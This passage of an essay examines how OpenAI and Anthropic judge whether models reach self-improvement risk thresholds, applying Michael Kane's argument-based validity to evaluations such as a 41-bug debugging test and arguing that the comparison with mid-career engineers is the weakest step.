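The entry-level threshold may nevertheless be harder to reach than the mid-career one. It requires a model to "fully automate" a junior researcher's work, so a model that does nine of ten duties brilliantly but can't do the tenth hasn't reached it. OpenAI's mid-career threshold concerns total impact, so a model's strengths can make up for its weaknesses. A mid-career engineer can normally do a junior's whole job, but a model with uneven skills might reach the mid-career threshold first.

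The evidence behind the ratings differs too. For Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic relied largely on a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily. None of them thought it could completely automate an entry-level researcher's job. The survey resembles the expert panels that set pass marks. The employees knew the job well, but they were judging their own company's product.

OpenAI relies more on tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, describes five evaluations for self-improvement. The one closest to an engineer's daily work uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41, below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High. The other evaluations cover writing fast code for OpenAI's own hardware, speeding up the training of a small language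 model, improving an existing model within five hours and competing in data science contests.

By November, OpenAI had released a stronger model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on the evaluations for High self-improvement capability. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High and GPT-6.2 Sol below High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

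Another label shows how loosely these terms relate to a career. Fortune (2026) reported in early September that OpenAI had, by its own metrics, achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks ...". About ten weeks later, its new model reached the level described by comparison with a mid-career engineer. A person would need years to make that step, but the intern label describes which tasks a system can do, while the mid-career label describes how much it helps researchers.

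The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI certifies itself on self-improvement. This was the only category in the GPT-5.5 system card without outside evaluators. An outside company, Irregular, tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, but OpenAI ran the five self-improvement evaluations itself. The essay also objects that OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to a "generational" improvement in models, but OpenAI never defines a generation in measurable terms. It proposes halting when METR's time horizon passes two months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time.

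Outsiders could check that number more easily than a job title. It would still depend on human levels transferring to models, because it assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for models in roughly the same way. The current thresholds may also change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

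### The steps from answers to a claim

The measurement researcher Michael Kane developed argument-based validity, a way to examine claims like these. The evaluator writes down every step from the observed performance to the conclusion and looks for evidence for each one, rather than asking whether the test is valid. The argument is only as strong as its weakest step, so more evidence for a step that is already well supported adds little.

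Kane's usual steps are scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. For example, 20 graded answers might be used to claim that a model can advise a payments team as a senior engineer would. Scoring goes from the answers to their grades and depends on the rubric and the graders. Generalisation goes from performance on the 20 questions to performance on all similar questions. Extrapolation goes from written questions to real advice, where the model may have to ask for logs, deal with a wrong reply and notice that the situation has changed. Decision goes from the conclusion that the model can give such advice to letting the team act on it without review.

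Claiming that a model is senior requires another step, comparing it with people at that level. The table applies all five steps to OpenAI's mid-career threshold, starting from the debugging evaluation in the GPT-6 Astra card.

| Step | What has to be true | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | A passing result means that the model really found the problem | Fairly good, since researchers had already solved each bug |
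| Generalisation | The model would do about as well on other bugs of this kind | Limited: with 41 bugs, the true rate could plausibly be between 63% and 88% |
| Extrapolation | Success on the tests carries over to a research engineer's work | Partial: five evaluations cover several technical skills, but not working with colleagues over months |
| Comparison | The help is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer's | Weak: the card gives the time experienced researchers took, but no results for mid-career engineers |
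| Decision | The safeguards that follow from the rating suit the risk | Depends on the cost of a wrong rating in each direction |

OpenAI acknowledges in its card that the extrapolation step has limits, since speeding up the training of a small model doesn't demonstrate the ability to run training at the largest scale. Adding another hundred bugs would improve generalisation but not the comparison, which is the weakest step.

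The threshold also concerns impact, and a test of what a model can do alone doesn't measure how much it helps others. Fortune quotes OpenAI as saying that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure is closer to the threshold's wording because it comes from real use. But it measures how much work the agents did rather than the value of that work, so it would rise even if three agents spent a day on an unnecessary experiment.

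A direct test would give some research teams the model and others a mid-career engineer for a few months. Reviewers would then compare the results without knowing which teams had the model. Since the threshold refers to 2024, no team could use newer AI tools, apart from the model being tested. The test would be expensive, and so slow that OpenAI would probably release another model before it finished.

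A company can allow for some of this uncertainty when it decides how to act on the rating. If it wrongly rates a model High, it pays for safeguards it didn't need, but if it wrongly rates the model below High, it may deploy the model without safeguards it did need. When the second mistake is much worse, the company can reasonably act on a High rating before anyone has shown that the model is as useful as a mid-career engineer. The same evidence would not justify replacing a mid-career engineer with the model, because overrating the model is the worse mistake in that decision.
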